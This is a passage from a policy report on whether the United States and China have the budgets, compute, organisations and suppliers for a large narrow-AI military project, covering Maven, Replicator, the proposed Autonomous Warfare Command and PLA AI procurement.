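Maven grew in this smaller way. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who became its founding director, had seen in Afghanistan in 2011 how valuable combined records could be. According to Lawfare, software from the data company Palantir combined scattered reports and revealed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

Project Maven began in 2017 with drone footage. After Google withdrew, Palantir became the main industrial partner, and the work gradually produced the Maven Smart System, which shows data from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an officer uses it. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. On a single screen, the officer selects one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders an attack, and watches the result. In 2024 Central Command's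 version drew on 179 data sources, which could have taken up to 15,931 links to join pair by pair.

Cukor said analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is right, software that did all the assembling would let the same people analyse about 33 times as much. Software that did only half of it would let them analyse slightly less than twice as much. This is a good reason to integrate the data thoroughly before buying more capable models.

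The best public measure of the benefit comes from exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a team of about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Comparing an exercise with a war is imprecise, but the difference is a hundredfold, so even a large error would leave a substantial benefit. In the war with Iran in 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

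These speeds are impressive, but the figures do not show how many targets the system missed or misidentified, which would matter most in an attack on a nuclear arsenal. Nearly all the figures come from the Pentagon, the army unit involved or Palantir.

Maven has grown quickly since 2024. The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Harper reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network. Adding the Army's $4 billion brings the total for the two efforts to about $6 billion in one year. The earlier cost estimate allowed $3 billion to $46 billion a year for integration and testing,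 so its lower figure now looks too low for anything more ambitious than what the United States is already doing.

Control of the programme has moved repeatedly. It started under the Pentagon's intelligence chief, and in 2022 the department split it between a mapping agency and the new AI office. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the Maven Smart System to move to the AI office and gave future contracting to the Army. He also told the department to make the system a program of record, meaning a formal programme with stable funding, by the end of September. According to ArcaMax, Feinberg wrote in his memo that he expected this status to bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability, which is rather late because officers were already using the system in a war.

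Maven's success is also incomplete. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. But anonymous sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the department had disclosed little evidence of progress beyond fragmented deployments, and an official did not say whether every command could use the latest tools. In September another official, James Mazol, told a conference that secure computing was one of the department's biggest problems, because it cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre. Stanley admitted that the department was not yet good at connecting its supply chains. The Pentagon therefore may not be able to replace weapons as fast as Maven finds targets for them.

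### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives the deadline as August 2025. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years, although the full cost remains unclear. By August 2024 the work involved 30 hardware and software contracts and more than 50 major subcontracts, according to *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024).

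The military had received hundreds of systems by Replicator's deadline, according to current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025) and a Congressional Research Service finding cited by Responsible Statecraft. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had testified in June that the programme had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands, and officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. These accounts can both be true, and if so, Replicator was late but had not failed, though a delay matters more to a state whose lead may last only a year.

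Responsibility for Replicator has also shifted several times. In 2025 it moved from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new group under Special Operations Command. In July 2026 Hegseth combined both organisations and a counter-drone task force under one manager, and a new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to build on their work by October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

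The merged organisation has reported much larger numbers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* puts the cost of this year's deliveries to Central Command at about $782 million. More than 24,000 of the systems delivered were counter-drone systems, and the rest included just over 1,300 attack drones and about 100 unmanned boats and submarines. The total covers the whole year, including the months before the merger, so it is weak evidence that merging the three bodies sped up deliveries.

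### One national project or several?

If separate organisations are so hard to coordinate, a government might prefer to merge them. The debate over such mergers is about general AI, but many of its arguments also apply to narrow AI.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposals would allow companies to remain separate, although their reference to the Manhattan Project suggests a single organisation. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

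Leopold Aschenbrenner expects something closer to a merger. In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American laboratories will more or less voluntarily join a national effort, with a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location. He wants to bring together the best scientists and every available chip. He also argues that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of such a powerful weapon.

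The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, prefers several projects under common direction. Its *Memos to the President* (January 2025) proposes parallel "moonshots", arguing that general AI depends on more than hardware and that the country can afford more than one attempt. A steering committee would report directly to the president, like the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which supported work on radar and the atomic bomb.

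*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from the Oxford research group Forethought, tentatively opposes a merger. Its main objection is that a merger would concentrate power, since rival companies can check one another and the government. It concludes that the effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad. A single project might be easier to guard, but it would also be a more tempting target and might push China to speed up.

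Pooling compute helps most when training one enormous model, so a narrow-AI project, which would train many small ones, would gain much less. Avoiding duplication is also a weaker reason to merge teams than it seems. Suppose three teams try to build a submarine detector, each has a 50 per cent chance of success, and they fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. By the square-root rule used earlier, a merged team would produce only about 1.7 times as much as one of the original teams, and it might put all its effort into the wrong idea.

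Relying on one supplier recently caused problems for the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on its classified networks and provided Maven's language abilities. After Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" of the model, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Under Secretary Emil Michael, quoted by CSIS, said he could not easily switch on other models because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. Officials had already told GAO that they worried about depending on a single company's AI software.

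Nobody on the Manhattan Project knew which way of making bomb material would work, so General Leslie Groves built plants for three methods of enriching uranium and reactors to make plutonium. The bomber came from a separate programme, which Aschenbrenner notes cost more than the Manhattan Project, and engineers had to modify the plane to carry the bombs. Groves had enough authority to keep these efforts compatible without merging them into one team.

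A narrow-AI project would probably do best with a similar arrangement. One authority would control data formats, access rules, joint tests and a large share of the budget, and at least two teams would work on each difficult component. This would preserve competition where ideas matter most, but it would do little to prevent the concentration of power. Whoever controlled the finished system would control its sensors and weapons, however many teams had built them. In Turchin's plan, that system would then police the whole world.

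### Could it stay secret?

A secret agency like the one Turchin had in mind could hide a laboratory, but an integrated system would be harder to hide because it needs users, suppliers and money from outside. More than 100,000 people use Maven, Palantir publishes demonstrations of it, and Congress receives budget requests and audits. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number of Replicator drones is classified, yet journalists still learned that it was in the hundreds. Foreign analysts learn about Chinese military AI from public tenders.

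Bletchley Park is the best counterexample. It had thousands of staff, yet the British public did not learn the full story until 1974. But the work was mainly listening and thinking, and it required no new satellites or missiles that others could see. The secret also reached the Soviet Union, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed it deciphered messages. Britain could survive that leak because the Soviet Union was then an ally. A state that wanted to dominate everyone would have to keep its secret from every capable intelligence service at once.

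Secrecy would also make integration harder. Security officers limit leaks by giving each team access only to its own part of the system, but an engineer who sees only that part may not notice that its data will cause errors in the next one. Letting more people see the whole system would help them find such faults, but it would also give spies more opportunities.

A government might do better to run the programme openly and hide only its purpose, since almost everything in Maven has an ordinary military use. Rivals would still respond to what the system could do, whatever the government said it was for.

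## Does the United States have the resources?

The United States can afford a large narrow-AI project, and most of the world's known AI computing power is in the country. But companies own most of that computing power, and as of early December 2026, Congress had not approved most of the money the Pentagon wanted for autonomous weapons. Coordination is the scarcest resource, because the command that would manage those weapons did not yet exist.

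### The $54.6 billion request

The Pentagon's most ambitious plan for autonomous weapons relies on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which succeeded Replicator in 2025 and helps the armed services adopt drones and the software that directs them. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to budget documents reviewed by DefenseScoop (2026). For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. That is more than the $52.8 billion it requested for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

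Nearly all of the increase, like most of the money for Golden Dome, depended on reconciliation. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists $53.6 billion in that part of the request under the name "Drone Dominance". This appears to be the same money under another label, and if so, 98 per cent of the group's budget rested on a bill that Congress had not passed. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks the sum down by purpose:

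| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones and other unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces that are under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| "Collaborative autonomy", or machines that work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Organisations and staff | 4.3 | 8% |

This report's earlier cost estimate overstated one year's spending on drones by counting the whole sum. Less than a third of that sum would buy unmanned systems, and only about a twelfth would fund work on making them cooperate, the part that most resembles Turchin's project.

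Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth described the money as a one-time investment that would take the military from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands, and eventually millions. Those numbers are plausible for the cheapest drones. An existing programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or about $2,900 each. At that price, $16.9 billion would buy 5.7 million. But small attack drones typically fly a few tens of kilometres, so even millions of them would not threaten a missile truck deep inside Russia or China, though they could matter a great deal in a regional war.

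The group's budget was only part of what the Pentagon requested. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts the full request for drones and counter-drone systems at nearly $74 billion. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon asked for another $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2, its plan to connect all American forces.

### What Congress had provided by December

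The US president requests defence money, and Congress authorises programmes in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and spending levels but provides no money. The Pentagon can spend only what Congress appropriates, and it "obligates" that money by signing contracts. Congress can also provide money outside the annual spending bills through reconciliation.

For the Autonomous Warfare Group, the stages looked like this in early December 2026:

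| Stage | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Received for fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | In law |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion | About $53.6 billion of it through reconciliation |
| Authorised for fiscal 2027 | No final figure | The House had passed its NDAA, but the full Senate had not |
| House committee's spending bill | $1 billion | Not law |
| Senate committee's draft spending bill | An additional $3 billion | Not law |
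| Appropriated for fiscal 2027 | Stopgap funding at roughly the 2026 rate | Due to expire on 11 December |

The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*, and the Senate figure comes from MeriTalk. If the Senate's $3 billion came on top of the roughly $1 billion in the regular request, the group would receive about $4 billion, a very large increase on 2026 but only 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted.

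Meanwhile, the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely repeats the previous year's spending. The House cleared it on 1 September, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that none of the twelve annual spending bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November. The White House was preparing for another stopgap lasting until 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). At the 2026 rate, the group would receive about $113 million in the first half of the fiscal year, or 0.2 per cent of its request.

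These figures understate American spending on drones, because other parts of the military buy them too. This year's deliveries of drones and counter-drone systems to Central Command alone cost about $782 million, more than three times the group's 2026 budget.

The reconciliation bill had poor prospects. In July the House adopted a budget resolution by two votes, but it contained only $60 billion for defence, and the administration wanted $350 billion. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the midterm elections, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, notes that the biggest obstacles had come from the president's own party. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill "is not going to happen", according to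 Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. He thought a version with about $100 billion for defence had better prospects. Even that might do little for autonomous weapons, since the House's $60 billion was largely for replacing munitions and paying for current conflicts.

Many of the objections were to how the weapons would be funded more than to the weapons themselves. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, Republican appropriators argued that companies will not invest in new factories without steady orders, which one-time money cannot provide. Stopgap laws do not extend reconciliation money, so a programme that relies on it can run out of funds while the rest of the government keeps operating. The Pentagon also spends such money slowly, and almost a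 year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, it had put only half of the law's funds under contract. At that pace, a fully funded Autonomous Warfare Group would have about $27 billion under contract after a year, and many of the weapons would still be in production.

The committee's bill shows how hard it is to move such large programmes into the regular budget. Its total of $1.073 trillion is almost exactly what the president had requested for the same accounts. The committee added about $92 billion for munitions, drones, missile defence and other priorities, so it must have taken a similar amount from elsewhere. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that the Pentagon might also give up some expensive conventional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones. But without the extra money, he said, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast",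 according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

The United States could afford to do this for a decade. The higher of the two ten-year estimates given earlier, $197 billion a year, is about 0.6 per cent of GDP, which the Senate committee's figures imply is about $33 trillion. The committee calculates that its bill, the largest of its kind in real terms, comes to 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average. But five successive Congresses would have to approve the spending, and the current one could not agree on funding for the first year.

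### Software against flying hours

Software raises a different budget problem, because the military often buys it with money that also pays for training and repairs. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on rapid AI adoption and stronger cyber defences across the government. Three days later, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, he directed every part of the national security establishment to speed up its use of AI. Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the Pentagon had the right strategy but lacked the funds to carry it out.

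Lackey starts with how military commands pay for software. Congress has created a special appropriation for software, but only as a pilot. Most commands still pay for their planning and decision tools from operations and maintenance accounts, which also cover exercises, flying hours and repairs. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, drained those accounts. By May the Pentagon had put the war's cost at $29 billion, a figure it admitted was incomplete, and the research centre CSIS later estimated $34 billion to $42 billion. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said the Navy was already cutting exercises and flying hours.

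In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including about $67 billion for defence. Of this, $17.3 billion was for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions. The nearest thing to an AI budget was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy. Lackey wanted Congress to add a separate sum for AI software. The Senate had not acted on the request by mid-November, according to Legal 500.

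Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to several commands, and he discloses that it would benefit from the spending he recommends. The mechanism he describes is still believable, because a commander who must choose this month between a software licence and a pilot's training has good reasons to choose the training. But pressure on an account does not prove that commands bought less AI. The number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026, while the account was under this pressure. A well-established system with strong backing can evidently keep growing, though newer products may suffer more.

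This matters less for Turchin's project than the reconciliation bill does, because software is a small part of the total cost and a determined government could set money aside for it. But it does show that an order to adopt AI doesn't provide the money to do so.

### Company spending and the location of compute

Private investment is far larger than the government's AI budget. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' investment plans after their first-quarter results. The $725 billion total is thirteen times the Autonomous Warfare Group's request and half the size of the entire defence request. Some of it would be of little use to a military AI project, such as the spending on Amazon's warehouses, and some of the new data centres are abroad. But most of the spending is for computing, and the companies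 did not need Congress to approve it.

Compute is also concentrated in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and some owners keep their machines secret. Chip sales have grown enormously since then, so the American share in late 2026 could be quite different. But even if it had fallen by 20 percentage points, the United States would still have more than half.

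A country's share of compute says little about what its military can use. Pilz and colleagues also found that companies' share of AI supercomputing power had doubled from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The chips in those buildings are busy running chatbots, search engines and business software, or training the next model. Before a military can use one for secret work, several things must happen:

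- The owner has to agree, or the government has to compel it.
- Somebody has to pay for the computing time and for moving other customers' work elsewhere.
- The building, its networks and its staff have to meet security rules for the data involved.
- Forces in the field need a connection that an enemy cannot jam, or else a smaller computer on the weapon itself.

Legal powers help mainly with getting chips. Since 1950, the Defense Production Act has let presidents require companies to fill military orders ahead of civilian ones. The Pentagon can use it to get chips before civilian buyers, but the Act cannot make a commercial data centre secure enough to hold data on the acoustic signatures of enemy submarines.

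The administration sought $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, this would pay for about one gigawatt of data centres, the same as the larger allowance for running specialised models in the earlier cost estimate. A narrow-AI project on that scale would therefore need only a small fraction of the country's compute. But the $46 billion was part of the same stalled reconciliation request. If it was also part of the $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2, as seems likely, nearly four-fifths of that budget was in doubt as well.

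The United States clearly has enough compute for Turchin's purpose, and probably many times more. Its military has much less compute that is cleared for secret data, but the government could make up the difference within a few years if it could pass a budget.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, in a speech at Quantico, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the military's scattered work on drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities". This is unusual because American commands usually direct operations, while the Army, Navy and Air Force recruit, train and buy equipment. The main exception is Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and can buy some of its equipment. Hegseth wanted similar powers for the new command so that drone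 users could quickly get manufacturers to make changes.

Despite the headline, the command was still a proposal. Hegseth gave the job of preparing it to a temporary team called Project Agincourt. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned boats and aircraft. Both report directly to Hegseth, who named the project after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war, so the battle is a poor precedent for hopes that a new weapon will bring lasting dominance.

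Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November. It contains these deadlines:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces, and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's proposed buying powers.
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander.
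- 1 October 2027: reach "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can begin its work.

Accounts differ on whether the plan's new combatant command needs a new law. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) argues that the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress, as Trump did when he re-established Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. Vincent writes that the command itself requires authorisation in law. The law firm's account is more convincing because it distinguishes creating the command from granting it special powers, and cites both a statute and a precedent.

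West and Strasiser wrote that, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". But he can delegate only the powers he already has. For example, he could let the command choose between competing drones, but could not give it a budget that Congress had refused to create.

In June, before Hegseth's announcement, the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed its own Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would go further than his. Greenberg Traurig reports that section 917 of the committee's defence bill would give it a separate budget line, units within each service, dedicated careers and authority over operational testing. The House bill had no such provision. By early December, support for the proposal looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.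 Funding for Hegseth's command was also uncertain. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that its start-up funds would come from the reconciliation bill.

For now, the organisation behind Project Agincourt can recommend how the services invest in autonomous systems and try out a new way of buying them. Greenberg Traurig expects most of the money and the actual purchasing to stay with the services. Lack of control over these has slowed earlier integration efforts. The services are also building their own organisations. On 1 October, the day after the speech, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, with a single executive in charge of buying the Army's autonomous systems. The command could make the Army easier to work with, or it could become another headquarters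 with its own plans.

Even the names are easy to confuse, because in April U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced a separate regional body for operations in Latin America with almost the same name.

The new command may help with staffing. Hegseth said each service would introduce careers in robotics, and the Army already has a specialty that lets warrant officers keep working with robots and teach other soldiers. Until now, a soldier who became skilled with robots might have had to leave that work to win promotion. Such careers would produce experienced operators and maintainers, but they would do much less for the shortage of engineers with security clearances, who can earn far more at a company. The United States has enough AI researchers for a narrow project, but its military still doesn't have enough people who can both build the systems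 and work with classified information.

The command would also cover much less than Turchin's project. It would manage drones and robots, while other organisations would still run missile defence, cyber operations, submarines, spy satellites and nuclear weapons. A disarming strike would need most of these to work together, and only the president has authority over them all. Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the military can transform itself with AI in the near future, especially where AI must be built into physical systems. The timetable supports this doubt, because even if Project Agincourt meets every deadline, it will spend a year preparing a command to begin work on one part of the problem, and Turchin expects a lead to last a year at most.

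### What the government can ask of the companies

The US government depends on AI companies more than they depend on its business. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That amount would cover less than two weeks of Anthropic's wages at the rate it was paying staff in early 2026. The government can't expect contracts this small to persuade a company to reorganise its research around military needs, though it can also offer prestige and access, or threaten to withdraw them.

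The government could reduce this dependence by using its own laboratories. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, directing the Energy Department to build a shared platform for AI in science that would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI models. The department also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has secure sites, cleared scientists and data that no company owns. These are more useful to a narrow-AI project than another large language model would be. But the mission's main purpose is scientific discovery, and the department relies on companies such as Nvidia for chips and on others for models.

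The government has also brought company leaders into military planning. At Quantico, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will try to identify the technologies that will matter in future wars. Its directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and former Speaker of the House Newt Gingrich. Musk and Luckey know much more about building new technology than most officials. They also run companies that could sell the military whatever the project recommends, so the Pentagon will need independent advice about their conclusions.

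The White House's main agreement with the companies concerns safety. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what they called an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the companies promised to adopt internal controls and appoint outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it gives the government no right to use the companies' chips, engineers or models.

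Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Trump had just promised to appoint somebody to oversee the accord, which is a more likely explanation than a military programme, despite the force's name, or a secret agency like Turchin's, despite the choice of an intelligence chief. Neither the accord nor the force amounts to a national project.

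The dispute over Claude is the best evidence of what happens when a company refuses. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from "any lawful use". The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to suppliers with ties to foreign enemies. In April, The Cipher Brief still called the matter an impasse. Anthropic's signature on the September accord shows that it and the White House could cooperate on safety, but the accord does not settle what the military may do with Claude.

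The Pentagon could punish Anthropic, but it did not get the model on the terms it wanted by doing so. A military that wants better staff work could tolerate the delay in switching to other suppliers. The delay would be more serious for Turchin's plan, which ends with a worldwide surveillance system and would probably need autonomous weapons to enforce it. Anthropic refused two uses close to these. A government with such a plan would need suppliers willing to help or unaware of the plan's purpose. Otherwise it would have to build the system with its own engineers, the people it finds hardest to hire.

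## Does China have the resources?

China has the money, researchers and factories for a large narrow-AI project, and probably enough computing power to train the specialised models. It is short of realistic military data, and there is little sign that its one-party government coordinates weapons projects better than the American government does. These judgements are less certain than those about the United States, because China publishes far less about its armed forces.

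### What the PLA spends on AI

Outsiders can only estimate what the PLA spends on AI. The Chinese government publishes a total defence budget each year but rarely explains how it divides the money. A 2019 white paper split the budget into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, with no line for AI. Researchers therefore count the contracts that PLA units announce, which leaves out classified purchases and whatever state-owned arms companies pay for themselves. Deciding what to count is also hard. If a $20 million aircraft contains a $200,000 program for recognising targets, either figure could be counted as AI spending.

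The best-known estimate of the PLA's spending on AI is now old. It comes from a 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. About 1.9 per cent of the public PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020 concerned AI or autonomy. CSET thought the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military, and described that figure as a minimum.

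There seems to be no newer published total. The closest substitute comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a later CSET study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $268 million a year. If the others were worth the same on average, the annual figure would be about $366 million, less than a quarter of the 2021 floor. This does not mean that spending has fallen, because the earlier figure was an estimate for the whole PLA, while the later one covers only public contracts, most of them small.

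The same notices are a better guide to growth. The PLA published 1,039 of them between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent, although the study gives 16 per cent. Their total value rose by 12.5 per cent. Spending on AI was therefore probably growing, unless PLA units had become more willing to publish notices.

Chinese and American spending are hard to compare because a dollar changed into yuan buys more labour in China than it would in America. Suppose the PLA spends $1.6 billion on AI, half on wages and local services at half the American price, and half on chips and other goods that cost the same in both countries. The same programme would cost $2.4 billion in America, because the wages and services alone would cost $1.6 billion there. The adjustment should be smaller for AI than for most military spending, because top Chinese researchers now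 earn nearly as much as those in Silicon Valley, and chips that America will not sell to China can cost more there than in America.

China could afford the project even at American prices. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about $249 billion, and most foreign estimates of its real spending are higher. The two ten-year estimates given earlier, $36 billion and $197 billion a year, equal about 14 and 79 per cent of that official budget. The larger sum would require either a huge shift of money within the armed forces or a much bigger budget, but it is only about 1 per cent of China's roughly $19 trillion economy. China's legislature has never rejected a budget, so a Chinese programme would not face the annual disputes that have held up Golden Dome and the Autonomous Warfare Group.

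### State firms and newer private ones

The 2,857 awards went to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where the subsidiaries named a parent, then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two awards. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report being owned by the state.

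| Type of supplier | Value of AI contracts, 2023–24 | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state firms got most of the money. The most successful of them, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), won 90 contracts. It makes radars and software for drone swarms, and it advertises a joint command system for the military services. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won at least 20 contracts.

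Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010, and McFaul and colleagues call them an emerging class of supplier. They may have emerged some time ago, since CSET found in 2021 that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. Some now make more than components. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone called the TB-001, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon.

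McFaul and colleagues also found that all three groups won just over 60 per cent of the contracts they bid for. The researchers take this as a sign that state firms face real competition, but it is weak evidence. Each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so many losing bids are missing. The sample also includes only organisations that had already won at least twice, which leaves out any private company that bid repeatedly and always lost.

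A large pool of suppliers gives China more ideas to choose from and lets it replace a company that fails, but it also gives the PLA more pieces to connect. Even the big institutions are less unified than they appear. CETC has dozens of semi-autonomous institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and 44 separate bodies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences bid for AI contracts in these two years.

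### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA wants, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. In these public documents, PLA units describe something they need and invite companies to offer it. Separate contract notices show who got the work. The study concentrates on systems for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

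Many of the requests are for narrow systems much like those on Turchin's list. PLA units wanted programs to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and to work out the orbits of satellites. One unit wanted to control more than 80 airborne systems at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of faked video, audio and text in at least ten languages.

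Probasco and colleagues noticed that the PLA was particularly interested in finding things under the sea, where the United States has an advantage. It asked for detectors and for programs to map ocean temperature, saltiness and background noise. These all affect how sound travels, so a navy needs to know what is normal before it can recognise a faint sign of a submarine. Better detection could help China a good deal in a war over Taiwan, when American attack submarines would have to come close. It would help much less with a disarming strike, because America's 14 ballistic-missile submarines carry missiles with a range of thousands of kilometres and can stay far from Chinese sensors.

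The PLA often requested systems within three to six months, usually for small sums. Probasco and colleagues conclude that it is trying out many cheap prototypes to see which work. This is a sensible way to develop narrow AI and is faster than most military purchasing. But a prototype's delivery time is weak evidence of fielding time, the time a military needs to get a working system into general use. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Many also excluded companies less than three years old, although the PLA evidently found DeepSeek, founded in 2023, too useful to exclude.

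A request also does not show whether anyone built the system, whether it worked, or whether soldiers use it. There were more than three times as many requests as award notices in the same two years, but the gap is not a failure rate, because units may publish several documents about one purchase and some awards never become public. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type, so their remarks about what the PLA emphasises are impressions from reading. Outsiders cannot easily check them because the documents are no longer online. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that no outsider can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

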